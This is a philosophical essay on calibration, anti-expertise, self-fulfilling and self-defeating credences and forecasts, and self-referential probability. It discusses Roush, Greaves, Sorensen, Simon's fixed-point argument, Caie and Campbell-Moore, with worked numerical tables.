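Sherrilyn Roush proposed in 2009 that a person in the doctor's position should treat her credence somewhat like the reading of a thermometer with a known error. The error appears in a calibration curve, which gives, for each credence x, the objective probability y that a proposition is true when she has credence x in it. If she is calibrated, y always equals x. Roush's rule is

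Cr(A given that my credence in A is x, and that the curve gives y at x) = y.

She derives it from David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which a person's credence should match what she takes the objective probability to be. Suppose the doctor's credence is x, and the objective probability is y when her credence is x. It then seems to follow that the objective probability is y, so by Lewis's principle she should adopt y as her credence. y can also be greater than x, in which case a person who learns that she is underconfident should become more confident.

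Suppose a witness is 90% confident that the man she picked out of a line-up is the murderer. She learns that witnesses as confident as she is are right 70% of the time, so under Roush's rule she should lower her confidence to 70%. But the calibration curve she uses must come from witnesses in circumstances like hers. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that, despite witnesses' reputation for overconfidence, a first identification made with high confidence is surprisingly accurate when the police test the witness properly. Even a highly confident identification is much less reliable when the line-up is unfair.

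She can use the curve without deciding whether her overconfidence was irrational. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2021) cites studies in which, under certain conditions, only 60% of the opinions people held with 80% confidence were true, and examines when researchers may infer irrationality from such figures. The answer matters for judging the witness, but Roush's rule depends only on how often people are right.

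But it matters a great deal when the researchers recorded the credences. Suppose the curve is the straight line c(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x, so c(0.9) = 0.7.

If the researchers asked witnesses for their first judgements, before anyone had told them about overconfidence, the curve applies to first judgements. The witness's first judgement was 0.9, so she moves to 0.7 and stops. She would be wrong to look up 0.7 on the curve, find 0.6, and move again, because the 0.6 applies to people who were 70% confident before any correction.

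Now suppose the curve describes final credences, which witnesses hold after making every correction they think right. Suppose also that her first judgement carries no further information once she knows her final credence. Witnesses who stop at 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, and those who stop at 0.6 are right 55% of the time. She needs a credence that the curve maps to itself, which means solving x = 0.25 + 0.5x, and the only solution is 0.5.

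| Credence | What the curve gives | Right place to stop if the curve describes first judgements of 0.9 | Right place to stop if the curve describes final credences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | no | yes |

Most real curves are closer to the first kind, because the people in the studies usually haven't seen the results. A curve for final credences is unlikely to stay crooked among people who know about it. If everyone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, and 70% of them are right, their final credences are calibrated. The curve can stay crooked only if people ignore it, or if the final credence is itself a symptom of the thing they are judging.

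### Objections to recalibration

Correcting credences one at a time can make them incoherent. Suppose the witness is sure that one of three men is the murderer, and gives them credences of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The straight-line curve turns these into 0.7, 0.275 and 0.275, which add up to 1.25. The sum can exceed 1 because 0.275 is an average over all the occasions on which people gave something a credence of 0.05, whatever they thought about the alternatives. She should instead look at how often each man was guilty when witnesses divided their credence among three men as she has. Those frequencies must add up to 1, though she will have fewer cases to go on.

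This reasoning could also lead to a regress, because her opinion about the curve might itself be unreliable, and so might her opinion about how reliable that opinion is. David Hume argued in 1739 that repeated doubts of this kind would eventually leave nothing of the original belief. But a doubt about a correction need not lower the credence further. Suppose the witness is 60% sure that the 70% figure applies to her, and thinks that otherwise she is calibrated. Her credence should then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. More doubt about the 70% figure would move her back towards 0.9. As long as these are the only two possibilities she takes seriously, further doubts change their weights but can't take her credence outside the range from 0.7 to 0.9. She also has no reason to consider another level of doubt unless she has some evidence about it.

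Another worry is that the track record overrides the evidence she started with. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz imagine Anton and Ana, who reason from the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that a proposition is true, and Ana concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right 60% of the time. If they simply match their confidence to their reliability, they end up 60% confident in opposite conclusions, although only Anton reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence actually supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ana can't follow this advice, because she can't tell from what she has learned which conclusion that is.

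Under Roush's rule, the evidence still matters, because a person's first judgement determines which point on the curve she looks up. With the straight line above, first judgements of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.7 and 0.55. The rule doesn't correct the mistake of someone who read the evidence the wrong way round, but it is hard to see how any rule she could actually follow would.

### Dennis and his arrogance

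Hilary Greaves's paper on epistemic decision theory has an example in which the final credence is the symptom. Dennis wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks that arrogant people tend to be sure they are not arrogant, and that people who readily believe it of themselves tend to be modest. Let A be the proposition that he is arrogant. His conditional credences follow a simple rule:

Cr(A given that my final credence in A is x) = 1 − x.

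Suppose Dennis settles on a credence of 0.2 that he is arrogant. By his own rule, someone who is 20% confident that he is arrogant is 80% likely to be arrogant, so Dennis moves to 0.8. But someone who is 80% confident of it is only 20% likely to be arrogant, so he has to move back to 0.2. If Dennis is coherent and knows his final credence x, then x must equal 1 − x, so x is 1/2.

He can be coherent at other values only if he is wrong about his own credence. When he is unsure of it, his rule implies that his credence in A should be 1 minus the credence he expects himself to have. He could therefore have a credence of 0.2 without contradiction only if he expected it to be 0.8 on average. If his estimate of his own credence is within 0.1 of the truth, his credence has to be between 0.45 and 0.55.

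The hiker's confidence affects whether she clears the gap, but Dennis's conclusions don't affect how arrogant he is. At 1/2 he merely stops giving himself evidence against his own opinion. Whether expected accuracy also favours 1/2 depends on whether he calculates it causally or evidentially.

The result also depends on Greaves's stipulation that Dennis's final credence is the evidence of whether he is arrogant. In real life, a man's unprompted answer is more likely to reveal his arrogance than the number he reaches by calculation. If Dennis first thought he was only 20% likely to be arrogant, and his rule describes first thoughts, he should move to 0.8 and stay there, as the witness stays at 0.7. Someone who thinks he is in Dennis's position should check whether he believes the evidence is his first credence or his final one before settling on 1/2.

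### Believing oneself an anti-expert

Dennis thinks his credence in a proposition is evidence against it. Roy Sorensen studied the extreme case, which he called anti-expertise. A person is an anti-expert about a proposition if she believes it and it is false, or doesn't believe it and it is true. Sorensen's example is a student who passes an exam only if he studies, and who studies only if he isn't sure he will pass. He will pass if and only if he isn't sure he will.

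Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, quote a similar example from Earl Conee. A brain scientist knows that all of a person's "N-fibres" will fire if and only if, on first considering the matter, the person judges that they won't all fire. When the scientist first considers his own N-fibres, he will be wrong whether he judges that they will all fire or that they won't.

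A person can reasonably think that someone else is an anti-expert, but Sorensen pointed out that she can't think it about herself if she is consistent and knows her own beliefs. Suppose she believes that it will rain and knows that she believes it. If she also thinks she is an anti-expert about rain, she has to conclude that it won't rain, which contradicts her belief. If instead she doesn't believe that it will rain, she has to conclude that it will.

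Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, extended the argument to credences and proved limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably take herself to be. The Brier score gives a simple limit of this kind. A coherent person who knows that her credence is x expects a penalty of x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.25. Her expected average penalty over any number of propositions is therefore also at most 0.25. An anti-expert, as defined here, is someone whose average penalty is at least 0.5, the score of a person who is certain about everything and right half the time. If she gave herself more than an even chance of being an anti-expert, she would expect an average penalty of more than 0.25, which is impossible. So she can't think that her present opinions about geology are probably that bad, although she can think that she knows nothing about it.

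Egan and Elga therefore distinguish news that one is unreliable from news that one is anti-reliable. A teacher with a failing memory can accept that he is unreliable. He might lower his credence that a student's name is Sarah from 0.99 to 0.90, which makes him much more responsive to other evidence. Suppose he overhears someone call her Kate, and that this is 50 times more likely if her name isn't Sarah. His credence falls to about 0.15. From 0.99, it would have fallen only to about 0.66. Anti-reliability calls for a different response. In another of their examples, a geologist studies Professor Z's record, finds that Z's opinions are mostly wrong, and then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say she should change her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert.

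The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the geologist without a reason to change her opinions. If she thinks only that she used to be an anti-expert, that doesn't count against her present opinions, and if she thinks she is one now, she is incoherent. The objection is weaker if the record describes her first judgements. She can then decide that the opinions she has just found by introspection come from a bad source, and correct them, without having the same complaint about the corrected ones. Under Roush's rule, this change is an ordinary response to evidence. The objection keeps its force if the record describes her final beliefs, because the same criticism then applies to any correction.

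Egan and Elga also assume that a rational person is certain of her own credences. Christensen rejects this assumption but accepts their main insight, that someone who is confident and accurate about her own credences can't be coherent if she badly distrusts them. Other philosophers have replied that the evidence of anti-expertise could be so overwhelming that a person ought to believe it and accept the incoherence. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues from cases that real people can become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. This is compatible with the proof, which is about people who are coherent and know their own credences. Few of us are like that, and a person who can't get rid of a bad habit of mind may do better to admit that she still has it.

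Conee's own answer is that the brain scientist should withhold judgement. If he does, he hasn't judged that his N-fibres won't all fire, so he can work out that they won't. He then has conclusive evidence for something he can't accept without making it false. Conee called such a proposition "evident, but rationally unacceptable". Sorensen replied that nobody could ever have good enough evidence that a proposition is true exactly when she doesn't believe it. Tal and Silva find that implausible, and it is hard to see why a scientist who had tested enough other people couldn't have such evidence about himself. Conee's answer requires giving up the idea that a person should always believe what her evidence establishes. It also works best for plain belief, where a person can withhold judgement instead of believing or disbelieving. A person who has to state a credence can't withhold in that way,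 because even 0.5 is a credence she can compare with her evidence.

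## Finding a credence that agrees with itself

In Promotion, another of Greaves's examples, Alice's credence affects the outcome, unlike Dennis's. Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss prefers people who seem unsure of themselves, and she can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. At 30% confidence she has a 70% chance, so she is too pessimistic, and at 70% confidence she has a 30% chance, so she is too optimistic. She needs a credence that is still right once she has it. Like Dennis, she has to solve x = 1 − x, which gives 1/2.

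The same procedure works in other cases. One writes down the response function f, solves f(x) = x, and checks the slope of f at each solution. The slope shows whether someone who starts slightly off and keeps revising will get closer to the solution or further away. It also shows how far the solution would move if f were slightly different.

Chan's two election formulas give different results for a candidate who would have an 80% chance if the forecast had no effect. Under drift, f(x) = 0.25x + 0.6, and the solution to f(x) = x is 0.8. Drift always leads back to the original chance, because a forecast equal to that chance leaves it unchanged. Under reversion, a forecast of 80% would lower her chance to about 69%. The equation f(x) = x is then a quadratic, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.73.

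### Existence and uniqueness

If f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. Let g(x) = f(x) − x, the amount by which the chance exceeds the credence. Because f(x) is a probability, g(0) can't be negative and g(1) can't be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, g(x) = 0 for some x, and there f(x) = x. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing exercise, which they credit to Simon. A pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without leaving the square, must touch the rising diagonal. If f has a jump, its graph can skip the diagonal, and there may be no fixed point.

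With more than two possible outcomes, the proof needs a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911. A forecast for three candidates consists of three numbers that add up to 1, so all such forecasts can be drawn as the points of a triangle, with certainty about one candidate at each corner. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous function from the triangle to itself has a fixed point. Suppose each candidate's real chance equals the forecast for the next candidate on the list, and the last candidate's equals the forecast for the first. This response rotates the triangle by a third of a turn and leaves only its centre in place, so the one correct forecast gives each candidate 1/3. If the forecaster had to rule somebody out, she could use only the triangle's edges and no forecast would be right, which is why the triangle must be filled in.

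Neither result shows that there is only one fixed point. A 1922 theorem of Stefan Banach's guarantees exactly one if the sensitivity of f, the most that the chance can move per point of change in the forecast, is some number k below 1. Two fixed points would violate this condition, because moving the forecast from one to the other would change the chance by the same amount. Under the same condition, repeated revision always converges to the fixed point, because each round reduces the remaining distance to at most k times what it was. Under drift, with k = 0.25, a forecaster who starts 40 percentage points away is less than one point away after three rounds.

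Banach's condition is sufficient for a unique fixed point, but not necessary. Reversion violates it near 0% and 100%, and Promotion violates it everywhere, but each has exactly one fixed point. Without the condition, though, Alice is no longer guaranteed to reach that point by revising her credence.

### The theorems of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because nobody else hears them. Their example was the market price of a commodity, which depends on how much suppliers produce, and that depends on the price they expect. Simon wrote about elections, where voters may move towards the candidate they expect to win (a bandwagon effect) or away from that candidate (an underdog effect).

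Both papers are about quantities, a price or a share of the vote, but the same mathematics applies to a credence. Suppose 52% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, and because of an underdog effect she loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, she gets 51%. To publish a forecast that comes true, the pollster should solve P = 52 − 0.5(P − 50), which gives about 51.3%. A forecast kept private would still be 52%.

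According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), the two papers assumed that the variables were bounded, as a vote share is between 0% and 100%, and that the functions relating them were continuous. Given these assumptions, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events lie in making a correct private prediction.

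### Objections to continuity

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon should not have used continuous variables, because a candidate in an election with 1,000 voters can get 513 votes or 514 but nothing in between. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in a 1998 letter, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was replying to the economist Steven Durlauf, who had said in a review that this missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

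Barrow is right about the theorem, but the objection matters little. Suppose that raising a published forecast by one vote never changes more than one person's vote. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1,000 votes, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and never falls by more than two votes at a time. It must therefore equal 1, 0 or −1 at some point, so some whole-number forecast is right to within one vote. The best forecast can miss by more than that only if several people change their votes at the same forecast, as can happen when many of them react to whether a candidate is above or below 50%. The objection is weaker still for credences, because only the probability of the outcome has to vary continuously, and the chance that a person votes can take any value between 60% and 70% even though she either votes or doesn't.

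*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. Aubert similarly doubted that mathematics alone could establish even what is possible in society. The critics are right to the extent that no theorem can show that real voters respond without jumps. But one consistent model in which an influential forecast comes true is enough to answer Morgenstern, whether or not any electorate fits it. Aubert also thought the proof redundant, since we know from experience that published election forecasts can come true. But those forecasts may have had no influence, so their success doesn't settle the question.

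The dispute continued into the 1990s with a social-psychological critique by Henshel (1995), *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, and another paper by Simon (1997), *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. Jordan (1980) had already published a more damaging result from within economics. *On the predictability of economic events* studies a general model of exchange under uncertainty and shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Harel also concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. Both conclusions are consistent with the 1954 theorems, which hold only where their assumptions do, but together they count against Grunberg and Modigliani's optimism about how often those assumptions hold.

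### How much of f the forecaster has to know

Even if a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, she would have to know every equation, including how far suppliers will believe her. Rothschild showed in 1964 that a farm market where prices respond to past expectations never reaches equilibrium if public forecasts are imperfect, even if people only partly believe them. If the forecasts are perfect and the market is stable to begin with, the price swings by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles.

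To get a single forecast right, the forecaster needs to know f only at the number she announces. If her estimate of f is never off by more than two percentage points, and she announces a fixed point of that estimate, the real chance will be within two points of her forecast.

Her credence may still be far from the true fixed point. Suppose the hiker's chance of clearing the gap is 0.95x + 0.04, but she thinks it is 0.95x + 0.02. She settles on 0.4, while the true fixed point is 0.8. Her credence is still nearly accurate, because her real chance at 0.4 is 0.42. In general, a small error in f moves the fixed point by about that error divided by (1 − slope). A slope of 0.95 multiplies the error by 20, whereas the slope of −1 in Promotion halves it. When the slope is close to 1, it is therefore easy to find a nearly accurate credence but very hard to identify the exactly accurate one.

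Sometimes the forecaster doesn't need to know how much influence she has. Under drift, the fixed point is the same however strong the pull, as long as α is below 1. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion with a model of many people who each choose between two actions and revise their expectations when these turn out wrong. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant proportion are hermits, the group has a stable equilibrium, and a forecaster who can predict it privately can also predict it publicly, without knowing how many people believe her. If all are trackers, the result depends on what they expect, so a forecast that they fully believe can come true even where no correct private prediction was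 possible.

### A bank run with three fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of the second kind of group. A newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast matches the chance of a run when the subtracted term is zero, which happens at forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The chance is lower than the forecast between 0.1 and 0.6, where the term is positive, and higher between 0.6 and 0.9, where the term is negative.

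Suppose the newspaper updates its forecast each day to the chance that the previous day's forecast produced, and readers respond to forecasts in the same way every time. The table shows two series of forecasts, one starting below 0.6 and one above.

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.687 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
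| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.899 |

The two forecasts start 10 points apart and end 80 points apart, although the newspaper follows the same rule in both cases and no news about the bank has arrived.

This happens because, close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by roughly the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so nearby forecasts move towards these two points, which are attracting. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so the distance grows by over a fifth each round, and the point is repelling. If f is falling, the slope is negative and the forecast lands on alternate sides of the fixed point. A fixed point is attracting if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repelling if it is above 1 or below −1.

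A repelling fixed point solves the equation as well as an attracting one does. If the newspaper prints 60%, the chance of a run is 60%, and if it prints 61%, the chance is 61.2%, an error that no reader would notice. The difference between attracting and repelling hardly matters for a forecast published once. It matters when someone keeps revising a forecast, or holds a credence that wavers a little from day to day, because small errors then build up near a repelling point. Accuracy after publication doesn't settle which of the three numbers the newspaper ought to print.

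### Why revising step by step can fail

Morgenstern's pessimism came from imagining this kind of revision. The forecaster allows for people's reaction and publishes a new forecast, people react again, and so on without end. Buck thought Grunberg and Modigliani had shown how to escape the regress when the successive forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood their theorem. A correct forecast can exist whether or not a series of wrong ones leads to it, and a forecaster who has solved the equation can publish the solution immediately.

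In Promotion, the clearest case, if Alice starts at 0.3 and keeps adopting the chance her last credence gave her, she moves to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and never reaches 1/2. The result depends on how strongly her boss reacts to her confidence. The next table compares her boss with one who reacts half as strongly and one who reacts one and a half times as strongly (with chances cut off at 0 and 1). With all three bosses, the only fixed point is 1/2.

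| Slope of f | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the most reactive boss, Alice ends up alternating between being certain that she will get the promotion and being certain that she won't, and she is completely wrong each time.

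She can stop the oscillation by moving only part of the way. Going halfway from 0.3 towards 0.7 takes her straight to 1/2. With the most reactive boss, the same policy takes her to 0.55, then 0.49, and soon very close to 1/2. But smaller steps don't help the newspaper reach 60%. From 61%, the revised figure is 61.2%, and going halfway, to 61.1%, still moves the forecast away from 60%.

For a single credence, bisection finds a fixed point whatever the slope of f, provided f is continuous and one can calculate f(x) without actually holding credence x. If f(x) is above x at one number and below x at another, some fixed point must lie between them. One tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still differ in this way, and repeats. Ten trials starting from 0 and 1 narrow the range to less than a thousandth. In the bank example, this search finds 0.1. A search starting from 0.2 and 0.8 finds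 0.6, which revision never reaches unless it starts there.

The method has no good equivalent when many numbers depend on one another, as in a statistical model with thousands of parameters whose predictions change the data. For such a model, step-by-step revision corresponds to retraining on the data the model has produced. Retraining converges if the strength of the feedback, adjusted for the shape of the loss function, is below 1, and it can fail at exactly 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that when this strength is even slightly above 1, finding a model that is approximately stable under retraining, by any method, can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in games generally. Computer scientists think it unlikely that any efficient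 method exists for that. The difficulty remains even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

The papers of 1954 showed that a suitable prediction exists but not how to find one efficiently. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the problem by aiming instead for forecasts that match the outcomes on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts partly at random can learn to make such forecasts from data, even where a small change in the forecast causes a jump in the response.

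## What to do when no credence agrees with itself

A response function with a jump may have no fixed point, and a single sentence is enough to produce one. Let X be the sentence:

My credence in X is below 1/2.

If Alice's credence in X is 0.3, X is true and her credence is too low. If her credence is 0.8, X is false and her credence is too high. A credence of exactly 0.5 is also too high, because it isn't below 1/2 and so X is false. The response function f(x) is 1 for every credence below 1/2 and 0 for all others. Its graph drops from the top of the square to the bottom without touching the diagonal, so no credence is right once Alice holds it.

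X resembles the sentence in the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true". But nobody can consistently call that sentence either true or false, whereas X is one or the other as soon as Alice has a credence in it. A friend who learns her credence can be certain about X, so X is a problem only for Alice.

### Cases without wordplay

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) argues against avoiding the problem by refusing to count X as a proper sentence. If a language can express basic arithmetic and ascribe probabilities to sentences, logicians can number its sentences and use the numbers to construct one that is equivalent to a claim about its own probability. A language too weak for this would also be too weak to express many ordinary generalisations about what people believe.

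The problem can also arise without a self-referential sentence. In Campbell-Moore's version of Promotion, Alice's boss promotes her exactly if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2. Greaves's version had a fixed point at 1/2, but the cut-off removes it. A brain scanner connected to a machine could replace the boss, with the machine paying Alice £100 exactly when her credence that it will pay is below 1/2.

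A real scanner would make small errors, which would bring back a fixed point. Suppose its readings have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chance of a payment is then 84% at a credence of 0.49, 50% at 0.50 and 16% at 0.51, so a credence of 0.50 matches the chance. But a very steep function can be almost as troublesome as a jump. If the cut-off were 30%, the fixed point would be about 30.5%. Someone who thought in whole percentages would miss it, because a credence of 30% would give her a 50% chance of a payment and a credence of 31% would give her a 16% chance.

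Errors of another kind don't help. Suppose Alice's sister has predicted whether Alice's credence that there is a banknote in a certain box will end up below 1/2. She has already put a note in the box if she predicted that it will, and left the box empty otherwise. If her predictions are right 90% of the time whatever credence Alice settles on, the probability that the note is there is 0.9 for credences below 1/2 and 0.1 for the others, so no credence matches the probability that goes with it. The same is true if she is right only 55% of the time, when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Alice's credence is evidence about whether the note is there, but it can't affect whether it is.

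### Coherence against self-knowledge

Alice can't obey the axioms of probability and also know exactly what her credence in X is. X is the claim that this credence is below 1/2. If her credence is below 1/2 and she is certain that it is, then she is certain of X, so her credence in X is 1, which is a contradiction. If her credence is at least 1/2 and she is certain of that, then she is certain that X is false, so her credence in X is 0, which is also a contradiction.

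She also loses money if she bets at prices that look fair given her credence. With a credence of 0.6, she pays 60p for a bet that returns £1 if X is true, but X is false, so she loses the 60p. With a credence of 0.3, she sells the same bet for 30p, but X is true, so she pays out £1 and loses 70p. Her smallest possible loss is 50p, at a credence of 0.5. Campbell-Moore sensibly concludes that she shouldn't bet at these prices, but this leaves open what she should believe.

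### Caie's case for incoherence

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that Alice should violate the probability axioms. He was responding to a popular argument for the axioms, on which any incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth however things turn out. Caie objected that the two sets are compared in the same circumstances. If changing one's credences changes the circumstances, he argued, each set should be judged by how close to the truth it would be if one held it.

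Let a be Alice's credence in X and b her credence in not-X, and take the average of the two Brier penalties. If a is below 1/2, X is true and the average is

½[(1 − a)² + b²].

Otherwise X is false and it is

½[a² + (1 − b)²].

If Alice is coherent, b equals 1 − a, and her lowest possible penalty is 0.25, with both credences at 1/2. If she is allowed to be incoherent, she can lower the penalty by keeping a at 1/2, which makes X false, and raising b to 1, which is then exactly right.

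| Credence in X | Credence in not-X | Coherent? | X is | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | yes | true | 0.563 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | true | 0.260 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | false | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | yes | false | 0.490 |
| 0.49 | 0 | no | true | 0.130 |
| 0.50 | 1 | no | false | 0.125 |

The pair in the last row has the lowest penalty. The usual argument for coherence implies that Alice should move from there to 0.25 and 0.75. The move would cut her penalty from 0.125 to about 0.063 if X stayed false, and from 0.625 to 0.563 if X were true throughout. But X is false before the move and true after it, so her penalty rises from 0.125 to 0.563.

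Caie's arithmetic is correct, but the state he recommends is strange. Alice would be certain that X is false and still give it a credence of 1/2, because X would become true if she lowered that credence.

### Campbell-Moore's reply

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in her thesis. She agrees that his way of scoring credences gives this result, but argues that the method's other results are a reason to reject it.

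Giving up coherence doesn't remove the conflict between coherence and self-knowledge, which Caie had also used to argue for incoherence. If we change "below 1/2" in X to "at most 1/2", the best pair becomes 1/2 in X and 0 in not-X. Alice's credence in X is then at most 1/2, but she is only 50% confident that it is.

The method can also require different credences in sentences that obviously mean the same thing. Suppose we score Alice on the original X and on "X or X". Only her credence in X affects whether the two sentences are true, so she gets the best score with 1/2 in X and 0 in "X or X". The method can even favour a negative credence, unless we rule these out in advance. Take a sentence that is true exactly when her credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. At −1/4 the sentence is false and the Brier penalty is 1/16, lower than at any credence from 0 to 1.

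The recommendation also depends on how one measures accuracy. Let Y be a sentence that is true if Alice's credence in Y is at most 0.5, and also if it is at most 0.6 and her credence in not-Y is at least 0.2. Both of the following pairs make Y true:

| Credence in Y | Credence in not-Y | Average Brier penalty | Average plain distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.30 |

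The second pair does better on the Brier score and the first on plain distance. Plain distance isn't a proper score, but Campbell-Moore shows that most pairs of measures disagree about some sentence, and that using only proper ones doesn't solve the problem. Plain distance also matters in practice here, because the credences that minimise it also minimise Alice's average guaranteed loss on £1 bets. So the pair with the best Brier score isn't the one that loses least to a bookmaker, whereas in ordinary cases accuracy and betting considerations both favour coherence.

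These results all come from giving Alice credit for making the world fit her credences. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, hold that a credence is good to the extent that it fits the world, and that it is no better for making the world fit it. Campbell-Moore agrees. But suppose Alice has a credence of 1/3 in X and knows that she does. X is then true, so the credences that fit the world are 1 in X and 0 in not-X. If she adopts them, X becomes false and she has to reverse them, which makes X true again. Rejecting Caie's method removes the strange recommendations but leaves Alice with none that she can follow and then stick to.

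### Sets of credences

Campbell-Moore proposes that Alice's state of mind can be a set of credences instead of a single number. Philosophers already use sets to describe people whose evidence is too vague to support a precise figure. To test a set, we suppose that Alice holds each credence in it in turn, and work out which credence would then be accurate. The set is stable if these accurate credences make up the original set.

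For X, any credence below 1/2 gives the answer 1, and any other credence gives 0. The set {0.4, 0.6} therefore gives {0, 1}, so it isn't stable. The set {0, 1} is stable because 0 gives 1 and 1 gives 0. The only other stable set is the empty set.

In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) reaches a similar result from Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences such as the liar are neither true nor false. Some sentences then have only a range of probabilities, and for X the range is 0 to 1. The theory also allows a weaker kind of self-knowledge, in which Alice has to be certain only of claims about her credences that are true in Kripke's sense. This removes the contradiction, because neither X nor not-X is true in that sense.

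Campbell-Moore's *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) uses a version of Kripke's theory that counts a claim as true if it holds on every acceptable way of making things precise. "X or not-X" is then true even when neither half is. According to Nick Hughes in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, her chapter *Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations*, published in April 2026 in a volume he edited, argues that this version of the theory avoids dilemmas like Alice's. Bowen's *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021) proposes the related response of suspending judgement.

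The scanner makes these proposals harder to accept. Suppose it pays unless it finds that Alice has a precise credence of at least 1/2 that it will pay. If she has no precise credence, it pays. She can work this out, so she should be certain that it will pay, but if she is certain, it won't. A defender can answer that Alice does have a precise credence, but it is indeterminate which one, so it is also indeterminate what the scanner will do. That is easier to believe about a sentence than about a machine that either hands over £100 or doesn't. Hughes reports a similar objection by Nick Leonard, who argues that some versions of the puzzle don't allow for suspending judgement.

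Even if the set is stable, it isn't informative. Someone deciding how much to pay for a bet on X learns only that the price should be from £0 to £1.

### Dilemmas without a rational answer

Other philosophers think that Alice will be irrational whatever she does. Hughes attributes this view of such cases to Thomas Brouwer and Graham Priest. In one of Hughes's examples, adapted from Douglas Odegard, a runner has compelling evidence that she will win a race, but knows that if she believes it she will become overconfident and lose. She ignores her evidence if she doesn't believe she will win, but if she does believe it, she has compelling evidence that she is wrong.

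In many other apparent dilemmas, two rules conflict, and one can reply that the more important rule wins. Hughes points out that this reply isn't available here, because the dilemma comes from a single rule, to believe what the evidence supports. Some philosophers appeal to indeterminacy instead. Leonard holds that there is no fact about which attitude the person should have. Caie proposed in 2012, before his argument about accuracy, that there is no fact about which attitude she has.

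A standard can be useful for judging beliefs even if nobody could meet it in a particular case, and failing to meet it then needn't deserve blame. This is a reply to the obvious objection to true dilemmas, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Even if every option breaks some requirement of rationality, one may still be the least bad. Christensen (2021) draws this distinction in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, and it helps with self-referential sentences, although the paper sets them aside.

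If we judge Alice's coherent options by their Brier scores, the least bad is 1/2, with a penalty of 0.25. Someone who holds the dilemma view can therefore advise her to choose 1/2. But this is Caie's way of ranking the options, and it favours the incoherent pair unless Alice has some independent reason to stay coherent.

### Giving up exact self-knowledge

The proof that Alice can't be coherent assumed that she knows exactly what her credence is. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that she can be coherent if she gives up a little of that knowledge. Under their principle, if her credence in a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, she is certain that it does.

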